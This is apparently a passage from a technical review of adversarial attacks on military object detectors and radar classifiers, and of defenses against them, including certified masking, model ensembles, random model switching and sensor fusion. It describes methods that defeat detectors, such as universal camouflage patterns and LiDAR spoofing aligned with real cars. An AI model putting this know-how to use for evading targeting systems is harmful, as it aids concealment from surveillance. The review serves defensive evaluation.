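There are two reasons not to expect figures like these in the field. First, *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset* (Milligan, 2026) points out that each image shows a single, centred vehicle with little clutter around it. On a newer dataset, moderately shifting or rotating the target greatly reduced performance. Second, the attack alters individual pixels, which has as little military relevance here as it does for camera images. Brignac and colleagues also simulated attacks that add a few false echoes to the target, which is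 closer to what an enemy could do from outside. Three echoes cut the undefended classifier's accuracy to about 30%. Wickramasinghe and colleagues did not test their networks against attacks of this kind.

Their results for ships were much lower, at 45 to 55% on clean images and 39 to 42% under attack, with five classes to choose from. They blame the difficult dataset, in which some classes are much rarer than others. It also had only 500 training images, compared with 2,747 for the vehicles. They note that labelled radar images are scarce because they are expensive to collect and often sensitive. The same must be true of most pictures of an enemy's newest equipment.

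### Training without enough images

*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the radar study of the same name, addresses this shortage. Its main test used a fixed camera looking down on a side street, with 780 images for training and 63 for testing. The target was an ordinary car with a patch on its roof. Adversarial training on so few images was highly unstable and gave bad results in every setting.

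Their alternative, ARMOR, drops the inner maximum. Developers first train the detector on the site's images in the usual way. They then black out everything outside the labelled boxes and put a patch of random pixels in the middle of each car, so that the detector learns to rely on the car itself, even when part of it is covered. Finally, they mix the full images back in. Without this last phase, the detector reported many false cars in images with normal backgrounds, and its AP on clean images was only 0.64. Adding the phase restored AP to 1.00.

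The table shows the detector's average confidence in the cars, to be read against the usual threshold of 0.5.

| Patch on the roof | Ordinary training | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Computed against the original detector | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Computed against the retrained detector | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Printed, computed against the original detector | 0.38 | 0.75 |

Most of the gain came from the black backgrounds. Random patches alone raised confidence against the attack in the third row from 0.14 to 0.25, and adding the black backgrounds raised it to 0.59.

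The method also worked on drone video of a car park, with a set of only 541 images. The retrained detector's average confidence was 0.71 against a patch computed for it, compared with 0.43 after ordinary training.

An average confidence of 0.62 is a good result for so little data, but it still means the detector missed some of the cars. Wang and colleagues also varied the attack in five ways, and the most effective variant lowered average confidence to 0.48, just under the usual threshold. The printed patches were a milder test because the researchers computed them without knowledge of the defense.

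Blur was a weakness here too. ARMOR's confidence was 0.65 on moving, palm-sized model cars without a patch, compared with 0.95 for ordinary training. The tests also did not include partly hidden cars. A military detector has to find trucks under trees and nets, and may need evidence from their surroundings, such as wheel tracks leading into a wood, which ARMOR blacks out in training.

### Retraining a system in the field

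When an army encounters a new pattern on enemy trucks, it needs pictures of the pattern before it can train a model to handle it. The pictures should come from the same sensors its drones use, at the heights and angles at which they fly. The army may have only a few blurred frames. Developers can paste or render the pattern onto older images, but only if they have seen enough of it to copy.

Training on examples of the attack may be enough against paint patterns designed by hand. If the white stripes on Russian trucks work because they are missing from the training data, adding labelled pictures of striped trucks should largely fix the problem, and the enemy would have to guess at the next design. An enemy that computes its patterns can start on a replacement as soon as it has a copy of the new model. In the Fraunhofer study, computing the replacement took an afternoon, whereas the defender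 had to retrain the whole detector.

The army then has to test the new model, and the studies above suggest what to look for. Testers should try every earlier pattern again, since Bayer and colleagues' detectors did worse against old patches when they trained only on new ones. They should repeat the tests in blur and bad weather, because a model can become more robust to an attack but less robust to ordinary conditions. They should also count false alarms and test the version that will fly. When Wickramasinghe and colleagues compressed one of their radar networks to run faster on a small chip, its accuracy under attack fell from 75.7% to 70.8%, which a test of the full-sized network would have missed.

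Finally, the new model has to reach the units. If a force flies several types of drone with different chips, its developers may have to compress and test the model separately for each. Drones that work without a data link can't download an update in flight, so the old pattern still works against them until someone loads the new model on the ground.

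## What can be proved about patches and camouflage?

Retraining and testing cannot rule out a better patch, but a certified defense can, for a limited class of attacks. It comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can change the result, whatever the attacker knows about the model or the defense. The proof guarantees nothing outside those limits, so it matters a great deal whether a real enemy would stay inside them.

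### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is probably the best-known way to certify a classifier, a model that gives a whole image one label. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved how far an attacker must move the image to change that label. Let *σ* be the strength of the noise and *p* the share of noisy copies that get the top label, which must be more than half. The label cannot change within a distance of

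$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ<sup>-1</sup>(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area under it to the left, so Φ<sup>-1</sup>(0.9) is about 1.28. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every colour value.

The proof relies on the overlap between the cloud of noisy copies around the original image and the cloud around the attacker's altered version. If the attacker changes the image only a little, the two clouds largely coincide, so the share of copies labelled "truck" can fall only by a limited amount. It cannot drop below one half until the change reaches size *R*.

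With noise of 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and a top-class share of 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32. A patch on 1% of a 224 by 224 colour image covers about 502 pixels, each with three colour values, or about 1,505 values in all. If the patch shifts each value by 0.5, it moves the image by 0.5 × √1,505, or about 19, which is about 60 times the radius.

Stronger noise does not help, because a radius of 19 at the same *p* would require noise of about 15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nothing in the image would be recognisable. Shifting one colour value of a single pixel by 0.5 already exceeds a radius of 0.32. These certificates are about faint changes to the whole image and give a defender no useful information about patches.

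### Hiding each part of the image in turn

An attacker can change the pixels in a patch as much as they like, but the patch covers only one part of the image. Masking defenses exploit this by blacking out each part of the image in turn, so unlike Segment and Complete, they don't have to find the patch first.

Suppose we divide a photograph of a truck into a grid of four by four cells, and the patch is at most one cell wide and one cell high. The patch touches at most two neighbouring columns and two neighbouring rows, so a black mask of two by two cells can always hide it. Such a mask fits on the grid in nine positions. The defender runs the classifier on the unmasked image and on the nine masked views, and raises a warning if any masked view gets a different label from the unmasked image.

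Suppose also that, without a patch, the classifier labels all nine views "truck". An attacker adds a patch that changes the label of the whole image to "rock". The patch may also change the labels of most of the masked views to "rock". But at least one mask hides the patch completely, so that view is identical to the same view of the clean image. The classifier must still label it "truck", so the labels disagree and the defender gets a warning. This argument doesn't depend on the pattern on the patch, so it holds even against an adaptive white-box attack.

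The proof fails if the classifier mislabels even one of the nine views of the clean image, perhaps because the mask covers the cab. An attacker could put the patch where that mask goes and try to make the classifier give the other eight views the same wrong label. Testers therefore check labelled images without patches in advance and report the share for which the proof holds. An image without this proof may still be hard to attack in practice.

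PatchCleanser, a defense from 2022, uses a second round of masks to recover the object's label, which a warning alone does not provide. It takes each view whose label differs from that of the whole image and applies every mask again. If the first mask hides the patch, the label stays "truck" under all nine second masks. If the first mask missed the patch and the view has a wrong label, one of the second masks hides the patch and restores "truck", so PatchCleanser rejects the wrong label. Recovery is guaranteed only if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. Fewer images meet that condition, and the second round can require up to 81 more views.

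### Newer certificates for classifiers

Three recent defenses develop this idea, but only for classifiers. The table compares them on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, with a square patch covering about 2% of each image. Their underlying networks differ somewhat, so small gaps between their scores mean little.

| Defense | What it guarantees | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified (%) |
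|---|---|---|---|
| Simple masking rule | A warning | 82.5 | 69.3 |
| HiCert | A warning | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| PatchCleanser | The right label | 83.9 | 62.1 |
| CertMask | The right label, but the proof has a gap | 84.5 | 75.5 |
| MRCert | The right label | 81.3 | 39.5 |
| MRCert | The right label and a certificate on any patched version | 81.3 | 15.6 |

*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, December 2025) presents HiCert, which accepts a mislabelled view of the clean image as long as the classifier's confidence in the wrong label is below a threshold, such as 0.8. To compensate, HiCert warns when any view disagrees with the label of the whole image or agrees with it at a confidence below the threshold. The attacker cannot alter the view that hides the patch, so if the attack changes the image's label to a wrong one, that view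 either disagrees with the new label or agrees with low confidence, which triggers a warning.

HiCert certifies nearly every image that the classifier gets right, but it raises many false alarms. It warned about 48.6% of the clean images that the classifier had labelled correctly, compared with 16.0% for the simple rule. With a threshold of 1, it would certify every image, but only because it would warn about every image. It is fairly fast, using 36 masked views and taking 0.16 seconds per image.

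In *CertMask* (November 2025), Lyu, Lin and colleagues try to recover the label in a single round of masking. They arrange overlapping masks so that exactly six of them hide a patch of known size, wherever it is. If the labels for the masked images disagree and one label occurs exactly six times, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common one.

The published theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that the vote then gives the right label. The settings for a 2% patch imply about 1,176 masked views. Suppose a patch changes the label to "rock" in 1,169 of them and leaves it as "truck" in seven, the six that hide the patch and one other. No label occurs exactly six times, so CertMask returns "rock". Such a patch might be hard to make, but a certificate is supposed to rule it out, so the 75.5% is not proved in the way the other figures are. The saving in computation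 is also doubtful. Lyu and colleagues give no running times, and two full rounds with 36 masks would take at most 1,296 doubly masked views, about 10% more than CertMask's 1,176.

Testers calculate the other certificates on clean images, but in practice an operator wants to know whether to trust the image on the screen, which may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) uses up to four masks at once to prove that no further patch on this image could change the label that MRCert returns. One such patch would be the piece of the original scene that the attacker's patch covers. Putting it back would restore the clean image, so the clean image must have the same label. The label may still be wrong if the classifier errs on the clean image, and the proof assumes that the attacker has used only one patch of limited size.

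The researchers also attacked 500 ImageNet photographs with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, about 0.5% of the image. MRCert returned the right label with a certificate in 35.1% of the cases where the patch fooled the undefended classifier. An earlier masking defense, PatchCURE, certified none of these images, and the researchers prove that it could not have certified any of them. Certifying the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

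A drone's software has to find a truck before labeling it. An army could run a certified classifier on the image inside each box its detector draws, but the classifier's guarantee would not cover a truck that the detector misses.

### Certificates for object detectors

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) presented the first certified defense of a detector against patches that hide objects. The defense runs an ordinary detector alongside a cruder network that only estimates where objects are. If the second network finds an object where the detector has drawn no box, the system raises an alert.

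The proof relies on each part of the second network using only a small piece of the image. The network divides a 416-by-416-pixel image into a 48-by-48 grid of overlapping squares, each 33 pixels wide, and computes a separate set of values for each square. A 32-by-32-pixel patch can overlap at most an 8-by-8 block of these squares. The software also replaces negative values with zero, so a patch can erase the evidence for an object in those squares but can't outweigh the evidence from the others. To certify an object, the tester takes each possible patch position in turn, erases the values the patch could affect, and checks that enough evidence remains every time to trigger an alert.

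*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) instead masks the image before running the detector. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and, for each line, blacks out first one side and then the other, giving 120 masked views. Unless a patch is very large, some of the lines miss it, and blacking out the patch's side of such a line hides it completely. The defender doesn't need to know the patch's size or shape. If enough of the object remains visible on the other side, an ordinary detector can find it.

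ObjectSeeker then has to remove duplicate boxes without letting the attacker remove a good one. It discards a box from a masked view only if more than 60% of that box lies inside a single box of the same class from the full image. Suppose a truck covers 100 units of area and a view without the patch produces a box of 50 units, all of it on the truck. An attacker could get this box discarded only by creating a false box that covers more than 30 units of the truck, so a box remains on the truck either way.

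The table shows the percentage of all objects that each defense certified, using the YOLOR detector and one square patch covering 1% of the image. VOC and COCO are sets of everyday photographs, with 20 and 80 object classes respectively. A patch is "distant" if it is separated from the object by more than 10% of the image's height and width, and "on the object" if it touches the object's box.

| Defense and dataset | Distant patch | Nearby patch | Patch on the object |
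|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard, VOC | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
| ObjectSeeker, VOC | 61.9 | 49.8 | 21.5 |
| DetectorGuard, COCO | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| ObjectSeeker, COCO | 44.6 | 31.8 | 18.1 |

These figures fit Xiang and colleagues' summary that the earlier defense certified roughly 30% of VOC objects and 10% of COCO objects against one distant patch. No defense could have scored 100%, because the researchers set the detector to find 80% of VOC objects and 60% of COCO objects on clean images. DetectorGuard does not guarantee an object's class, so the table uses a version of ObjectSeeker that doesn't either. Guaranteeing the class lowers ObjectSeeker's shares by about 3 percentage points.

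On KITTI, a set of driving scenes, Xiang and Mittal certified 30.6% of objects against a distant patch, 10.9% against a nearby one and only 2.1% against one on the object, although the patch was smaller, covering about 0.6% of the image.

A "certified" object may also be poorly located. ObjectSeeker accepts any box that overlaps part of the object, even a box around the whole image. Xiang and colleagues also tested a stricter version, in which the box and the object had to share at least half of their combined area. This version could certify objects only against patches far from the object, and it certified 48% of VOC objects and 38% of COCO objects. A rough box would not be accurate enough to guide a weapon, though it may be enough to make an analyst look again.

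Both defenses lower average precision (AP) on clean images by about one point or less. They differ far more in how much computing they need. With two graphics cards, DetectorGuard took 54.2 milliseconds per VOC image, compared with 54.0 for the detector alone. With one card, it takes about twice as long as the detector. ObjectSeeker runs the detector 121 times per image, and it reached 25 images a second with eight graphics cards and some further shortcuts. A ground station might have that much hardware, but a small drone does not. DetectorGuard certifies more objects than ObjectSeeker when the defender has less than about 20 times the computing a plain detector needs.

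### Do the assumptions hold on a battlefield?

A truck's crew can paint the truck itself, so the relevant column of the table is the last one, which covers patches on the object. These patches are also the worst case, since the certified share was the same when Xiang and colleagues allowed the patch to be anywhere in the image.

The proofs also assume that each image contains only one patch. A frame showing three trucks with one painted patch each contains three, and ObjectSeeker's half-image masks may be unable to hide them all and still leave a truck visible. Xiang and colleagues tried two patches of 0.5% each on 200 VOC images, using every combination of two masks from a set of 40. The certified share for patches on the object was 5.1%, compared with 18.0% for a single patch of the same total area on the full test set. The 5.1% is not fully proved, because there were too many pairs of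 positions to check them all, so the researchers checked one in 2,500.

Small targets are a problem because a mask that hides the patch also hides much of the target. In COCO, 47.2% of objects are smaller than a patch on 1% of the image, so such a patch can cover them completely. A patch that size would be unrealistically large in an aerial image, though. In a drone image showing a square of ground 100 metres across, a 1% patch would be 10 metres square, while a truck 8 metres long and 2.5 metres wide would take up only 0.2% of the image.

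A one-metre pattern in the middle of the roof is more plausible, but ObjectSeeker would still struggle with it. Any half-image mask that hides this pattern leaves the detector at most about 22 by 16 pixels from which to recognise the truck. Neither study tested aerial images, but Xiang and Mittal found that DetectorGuard certifies more objects in classes that tend to fill more of the image. For instance, it certified about 60% of the dogs in VOC against a nearby patch.

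None of these methods work against camouflage that covers the whole vehicle, since any mask that hides the pattern also hides the vehicle. Choosing better masks would not solve this, because in these proofs the attacker can give the pixels the pattern covers any values. An attacker who controlled every pixel of the truck could replace it with a picture of the grass behind it, and then no person or program could find it. Xiang and colleagues exclude this case for that reason.

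The proofs assume an attacker can change each pixel more freely than real paint allows, as Xiang and colleagues acknowledge. A painted truck keeps its outline and its shadow, and a person still recognises it. The proofs also assume the attacker can cover less of the vehicle than real camouflage can. A certificate against camouflage would need a mathematical description of everything paint can do to an image, from any angle and in any light, and none of these studies has one.

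For now, the certificates suit a fixed camera at a checkpoint better than they suit a drone. Vehicles at a checkpoint are close and fill much of the image, the computer can be large, and a guard can respond to a false alarm by walking over to look.

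## Do several different models resist better than one?

The masking defenses show one model many versions of an image. A defender can also show the image to several models, or keep changing the model, in the hope that a pattern that fools one will not fool the rest. How well this works depends on how often attacks transfer from one model to another.

### Why attacks transfer

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors of faked or manipulated pictures of faces, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. Pretraining is a long first round of training on a general dataset, before developers adapt the network to their own task. The researchers attacked each detector with faint changes to the whole image, then tested the altered images on the other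 59.

The table shows how many percentage points the attack success rate rose when two detectors shared one property, with the others held fixed. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks. The attack in the last column also had to survive small shifts, rotations and noise.

| What the two detectors share | AutoAttack | Attack built to survive shifts and noise |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
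| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family of designs | 3.7 | 7.1 |

A printed pattern also has to work from different viewpoints, so the last column is probably the better guide for military purposes. It suggests that two models with different designs can still fail against the same attack if they were trained on the same data.

One explanation is that the data determine which features overlap inside a network. A network has to represent more features than it has room for, so some overlap, and an attack can exploit this. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports tests on pairs of models trained from different random starting points. Attacks transferred between the models 98% of the time when all the features in the data were correlated, 33% when they were correlated in pairs and 5% when they were uncorrelated.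 Training on correlated data apparently leads separate models to develop the same overlaps.

However, attacks that fool one model often fail against another. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered images to fool an ordinary classifier, changing each pixel by at most 4/255, and tested them on three classifiers with other designs. A simple attack transferred 2.8% of the time, and the best of seven attacks transferred 14.3% of the time. Even between an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of the same network, the simple attack succeeded only 0.4% of the time in one direction and 5.6% in the other.

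Conspicuous patterns seem to transfer better. On drone images of vehicles, a patch built against the detector YOLOv5 succeeded against three other detectors 48 to 57% of the time, according to *CDUPatch* (2025).

### Voting

Suppose an attack fools each of three models 30% of the time, and the system follows the majority. If the failures are independent, the attack fools at least two models with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6%. If they are not independent, this probability can be very different, even though the attack still fools each model 30% of the time.

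| How the failures coincide | Attacks that fool the majority |
|---|---|
| No image fools more than one model | 0% |
| Failures are independent | 21.6% |
| The same images fool all three | 30% |
| Each successful image fools exactly two | 45% |

Adding models helps much less than making their errors different. Five models that fail independently would lower the failure rate to 16.3%, but a hundred that always fail together would leave it at 30%. An attacker who knows about the vote would aim for the case in the last row, since fooling the third model as well gains nothing.

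The models in an ordinary ensemble, a group that decides together, seem to fail on the same attacks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, trained groups of three, five and eight small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny everyday photographs in ten classes, and averaged their outputs. The groups were about 94% accurate on clean images. The researchers then built attacks on separate groups trained the same way, changing each pixel by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell to zero for all three sizes. The test was strict, because an image counted as correct only if the group resisted all 30 attacked versions of it, but eight models were evidently no safer than three.

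A system that looks for trucks could raise an alert whenever any of its three detectors finds one, instead of following the majority. A pattern would then have to fool all three to hide a truck. If it fools each detector 30% of the time, independently of the others, it fools all three 2.7% of the time. This rule also produces more false alarms. If each detector raises one on 5% of empty scenes, again independently, the system raises one on about 14%.

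### Training models to fail differently

Yang and colleagues' own method, DVERGE, is meant to remove the shared weaknesses during training. It takes two training images, say a truck and a frog, and makes small changes to the frog until one of the networks responds internally much as it does to the truck. A person still sees a frog. The other networks then train on the changed picture with the label "frog", which discourages them from using the features that misled the first. The process repeats with each network in turn as the one misled.

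Among three networks trained this way, only 3 to 6% of the attacks that fooled one also fooled another. With ADP, an earlier method that encourages varied outputs, the figure was 60 to 70%.

The next table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of whole groups when the attacker changes each pixel by up to 0.03. In the "copied defense" column, the attacker trains a new group with the same method and uses it to build the attack.

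| Group | Clean | Transfer from ordinary models | Transfer from a copied defense | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 ordinary networks | 94.4 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 3 with DVERGE | 91.3 | 51.0 | 23.8 | 2.2 |
| 8 with DVERGE | 91.1 | 65.0 | 32.0 | 10.7 |
| 8 with adversarial training | 79.4 | 74.9 | – | 48.9 |
| 8 with both | 85.0 | 76.8 | – | 40.8 |

DVERGE only slightly reduces accuracy on clean images and gives considerable protection against an attacker who knows neither the models nor the method. An attacker who knows only the method can halve the accuracy of the larger group of models, and one who has the networks themselves can defeat the defense almost completely. Adding adversarial training gives a more useful compromise. DARPA funded this work, but the tests used only CIFAR-10, and open tests of such ensembles on military targets seem to be lacking.

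Later work shows that an ensemble can score well on a measure of diversity and still be easy to fool. One approach is to train models so that their slopes, which a white-box attacker follows, point in different directions. In *TRS* (2021), an ensemble trained only for this kept 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a simple one-step attack, but none against several others. The slopes may differ at the original image but agree a few steps away. The paper's method therefore also smooths the models, so that their slopes change less from one point to the next.

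Making each model more robust can also make the models more alike. Adversarially trained models learn to focus on the same meaningful parts of an image, according to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), so an attack on those parts transfers well between them. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), limiting how sharply each model's output can change made the models individually more robust but less diverse, and attacks transferred between them more often.

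Wang and colleagues found a much more severe form of the same problem among defenses that clean up an image before classification. They built attacks against one such filter and tried them on eight others, which used blurring, compression or AI image generators. The attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. All the filters fed the same classifier, so the result doesn't show whether using different classifiers as well would help. But a defender who switches at random among filters of this kind can't expect much protection.

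### Changing the model

A moving-target defense changes the deployed model so that what an attacker has learned about it goes out of date. The defender can replace the model every few weeks or pick one at random for each image. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) describes a version that uses a pool of varied models, instead of a single fixed one, to detect false readings in electricity networks. The defense is suited to stopping attackers who have to probe a system to learn about it. In an experiment in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), randomizing the answers to such probes cut the rate of effective attacks by 22.9% on average.

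Choosing among models at random looked more effective on images until researchers designed an attack for it. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) studied a system that picks one of two networks at random for each CIFAR-10 image, and measured its accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 8/255.

| System | Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | Standard white-box | 45.7 |
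| Random choice of two | On the networks' average loss | 61.1 |
| Random choice of two | Designed for random choice | 40.7 |

Earlier researchers tested the defense by attacking the average loss, which seems a natural way to deal with randomness but can miss changes that would often fool the system. Suppose brightening one area of an image fools network A and darkening the same area fools network B. The slopes of the two networks' losses then largely cancel, and the attack may fool neither, although either change would have fooled the system about half the time. Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack takes the networks one at a time and keeps a change only if it does not raise the system's expected accuracy.

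Under that attack, the random pair did worse than the single network with all five designs and on all four datasets tested. The defender's best policy was to use the adversarially trained network every time. The accuracy of a random choice among three DVERGE networks fell from 43.4% to 14.9%.

*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) works out conditions under which random choice can still help. A drone also has an advantage that these single-image tests leave out, because it can switch models between frames while the paint stays the same. If a pattern hides a truck from two of three models, and the drone picks a model at random for each of five frames, it misses the truck in all five with probability (2/3)⁵, or about 13%, but if the pattern fools all three models, the drone misses the truck every time.

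### Attacking many models at once

An attacker who doesn't know which model is in use can compute one pattern against several models. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025), attacks that made faint changes to whole images were computed on two ordinary classifiers and succeeded against seven defended ones 84.3% of the time on average. Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to people with clothing computed to beat several defenses.

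In the most relevant test for vehicles, Liu, Wang and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology computed a camouflage pattern for a car against four detectors together (*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, May 2026). They chose detectors whose slopes differed as much as possible, because a weakness shared by very different detectors is likely to be shared by others. A defender would want diverse models for much the same reason. Patterns built on two similar detectors transferred far worse than patterns built on two dissimilar ones. Adding a third detector and then a fourth helped each time, but a fifth added almost nothing.

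The table gives the share of views in which the camouflage pushed the detector's confidence in the car below 50%.

| Detectors attacked | Driving simulator (%) | 1:18 scale model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The four used to build the pattern | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| Other convolutional networks | 82.1 | 72.8 |
| Other transformers | 80.0 | 70.6 |

Convolutional networks and transformers are the two main families of vision model. The pattern worked at least as well against detectors that were not used to create it, so keeping the model secret or using an unusual design would not have given much protection.

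The pattern's success rate fell by about 10 percentage points outside the simulator, which the researchers attributed to differences between the simulated and real scenes. Dust, shadows and worn paint on a full-sized vehicle outdoors might reduce it further, but nobody tested one. The other detectors were also not trained to fail differently, so the study does not show how well the pattern would work against an ensemble like DVERGE.

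At these success rates, voting can hurt the defender. If a pattern fools each of three models 70% of the time and the failures are independent, it fools the majority 78% of the time. A majority vote helps only when each model is right more often than not. Letting any one model raise an alert would do better here, with a miss rate of 34%.

Mamede and colleagues show how much a large collection of models could help an attacker. An attack built on one of their detectors fooled another only 7% or 20% of the time on average, depending on the attack. When they counted an attack on an image as successful if any version from a collection of detectors fooled the target, the rate rose to 64%, even without detectors that had the target's exact design or its full set of training images. This is an upper limit, because a truck can wear only one pattern at a time and the attacker would have to know which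 one to use.

### What it costs to field several models

Three models that vote need about three times the computing of one. A small drone whose computer can run one model on at most 30 frames a second could run all three on only about 10. The developer could use smaller models, but they would probably be less accurate. Picking one model at random for each image needs no extra computing, though the drone still has to store the whole pool. Training also takes longer. Yang and colleagues needed 10.5 hours to train three DVERGE networks, compared with one hour for three ordinary ones.

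Every model in the pool also needs testing and approval. Eight models on four types of drone make 32 versions, and testers have to check how attacks transfer between models as well as how each model performs alone. The average transfer rate can be low even when attacks transfer easily from one model to another. In one of Yang and colleagues' groups of five networks, 79% of the attacks on the second network also fooled the fourth, although most other pairs had become safer. After a mistaken strike, investigators would need a record of which model was running.

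Real diversity may be the hardest thing to buy, because two suppliers can deliver different software built from the same public pretrained network. Sharing a pretrained network raised transfer by 9 to 21 percentage points in Mamede and colleagues' tests. The suppliers may also have trained their models on the same scarce pictures of enemy vehicles. Giving each model its own images would reduce the overlap, but splitting a set like the vehicle study's 2,747 radar images among three models would leave each with about 900. An army that wants diverse models therefore has to ask its suppliers where their data and pretrained networks came from, and run its own tests for transfer.

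A military using several models also has to decide where to keep them. If every drone carries all the models, an enemy who recovers one drone intact can design an attack against all of them together. If each drone carries a different model, the enemy gets only one, and a pattern built to fool it may not fool the others. This second arrangement needs no extra computing on board, but each drone is only as robust as the one model it carries.

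## Does combining sensors stop an attack on one of them?

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one judgment, in the hope that an enemy who wants to hide a truck will have to fool every sensor at once. Three camera models on the same drone all analyze images of the same paint, but a radar or a thermal camera measures something else, so a pattern computed to fool cameras may have no effect on it. Whether the enemy has to fool every sensor depends on how the software combines the data.

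### Early, middle and late fusion

Suppose a drone uses a daylight camera and a thermal camera to find a truck. In early fusion, the software stacks the two images, so that each point has three colour values and a heat value, and feeds the stack to a single network. In middle fusion, each image first goes through its own network, which turns it into features, the internal numbers that describe edges, shapes and parts. The software then merges the two sets of features, and further layers use them to detect the truck. In late fusion, each sensor has a nearly complete detector, and the software combines the detectors' results.

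The simplest kind of late fusion combines the sensors' separate detections with a fixed rule. Suppose a pattern hides a truck from the daylight camera 70% of the time, and the thermal camera independently misses it 20% of the time for ordinary reasons. If one detection is enough to raise an alert, the system misses the truck only when both sensors do, which is 14% of the time. If both sensors have to detect the truck, the system misses it 76% of the time. The second rule reduces false alarms, but it lets the enemy hide a truck by fooling either sensor.

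Early and middle fusion usually have no such rule. The network learns from examples how much weight to give each sensor, and in those examples both sensors nearly always work. Training therefore doesn't penalize a network for relying almost entirely on the more informative sensor.

Even a balanced network can fail when one sensor does. Suppose a network averages scores from three sensors, with positive scores meaning "truck". Normally each score is +2. If an attack on the camera pushes its score to −10, the average becomes −2 and the network misses the truck. A majority vote would have detected it, because the other two sensors still score +2. DetectorGuard prevents one sensor from overriding the others this way by banning negative values, which ordinary fusion networks allow.

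### The early case for fusion

The first studies were fairly encouraging. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR, which uses laser pulses to measure distances and produce a 3D point cloud. On clean Waymo driving data, the two fused detectors had a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.35 and 0.36, compared with 0.32 for the camera alone and 0.24 for LiDAR alone. When the researchers attacked one sensor, the fused detectors also did better than a detector that used only that sensor. Early fusion resisted attacks on the whole camera image much better than late fusion, but the two were nearly equal against other attacks.

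Adversarial training worked badly on these detectors. Training the early-fusion detector on attacks against the whole camera image cut its mAP on clean data from 0.36 to 0.20 and made it less robust to all but the strongest camera attacks. Training on attacks against one sensor also made the detectors more vulnerable to attacks on the other. Training on both together reduced these side effects but added little robustness.

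*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) examines an attack that uses false laser echoes to make a LiDAR record a car that isn't there. Against three algorithms that combine camera and LiDAR data, a simple version of this attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time, because the camera image showed nothing where the false car was supposed to be. A fourth algorithm, EPNET, was much easier to fool, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

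The researchers then placed the false points in line with a real car. A single camera can't measure distance, so its picture of the real car also matched the false one, and the two sensors appeared to agree. This attack compromised all eight algorithms they tested, five of which used fusion. The 5% figure therefore applies to an attacker who ignores the second sensor. In simulation, almost every real car 15 to 40 metres away could be used to create a false one in at least one of many attempts, so a single attempt would succeed less often. The researchers also used real equipment to put the false points in the right place, but they did not fully demonstrate the attack with both the attacker and the target car moving.

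### Attacks through a single sensor

*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) studied attacks optimized against one source while the others are left untouched. The detector used three inputs from the KITTI driving data: a camera image, a depth map from LiDAR, and a second depth map estimated from a pair of cameras. The attacker could change every value in one input by up to 16/256 of its range. The table shows average precision (AP) for cars, out of 100.

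| Fusion method | No attack | Image attacked | LiDAR attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Learned weights, trained on attacks | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Odd-one-out | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Attacked source left out | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

The last row shows that any two of the inputs were enough to find the cars. Ordinary fusion still failed, as in the averaging example above, and did not do significantly better than a single-sensor detector under the same attack. This seems to contradict the 2020 study, but the strength of the attack may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues' detectors, fused or not, also did very badly when the attack on the whole image was strong enough.

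An attacker in the field would be more likely to print a patch. In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six camera-LiDAR models through the camera alone, using nuScenes, a public driving dataset. They chose the camera because it is cheaper to attack, although LiDAR contributes more to these models' accuracy.

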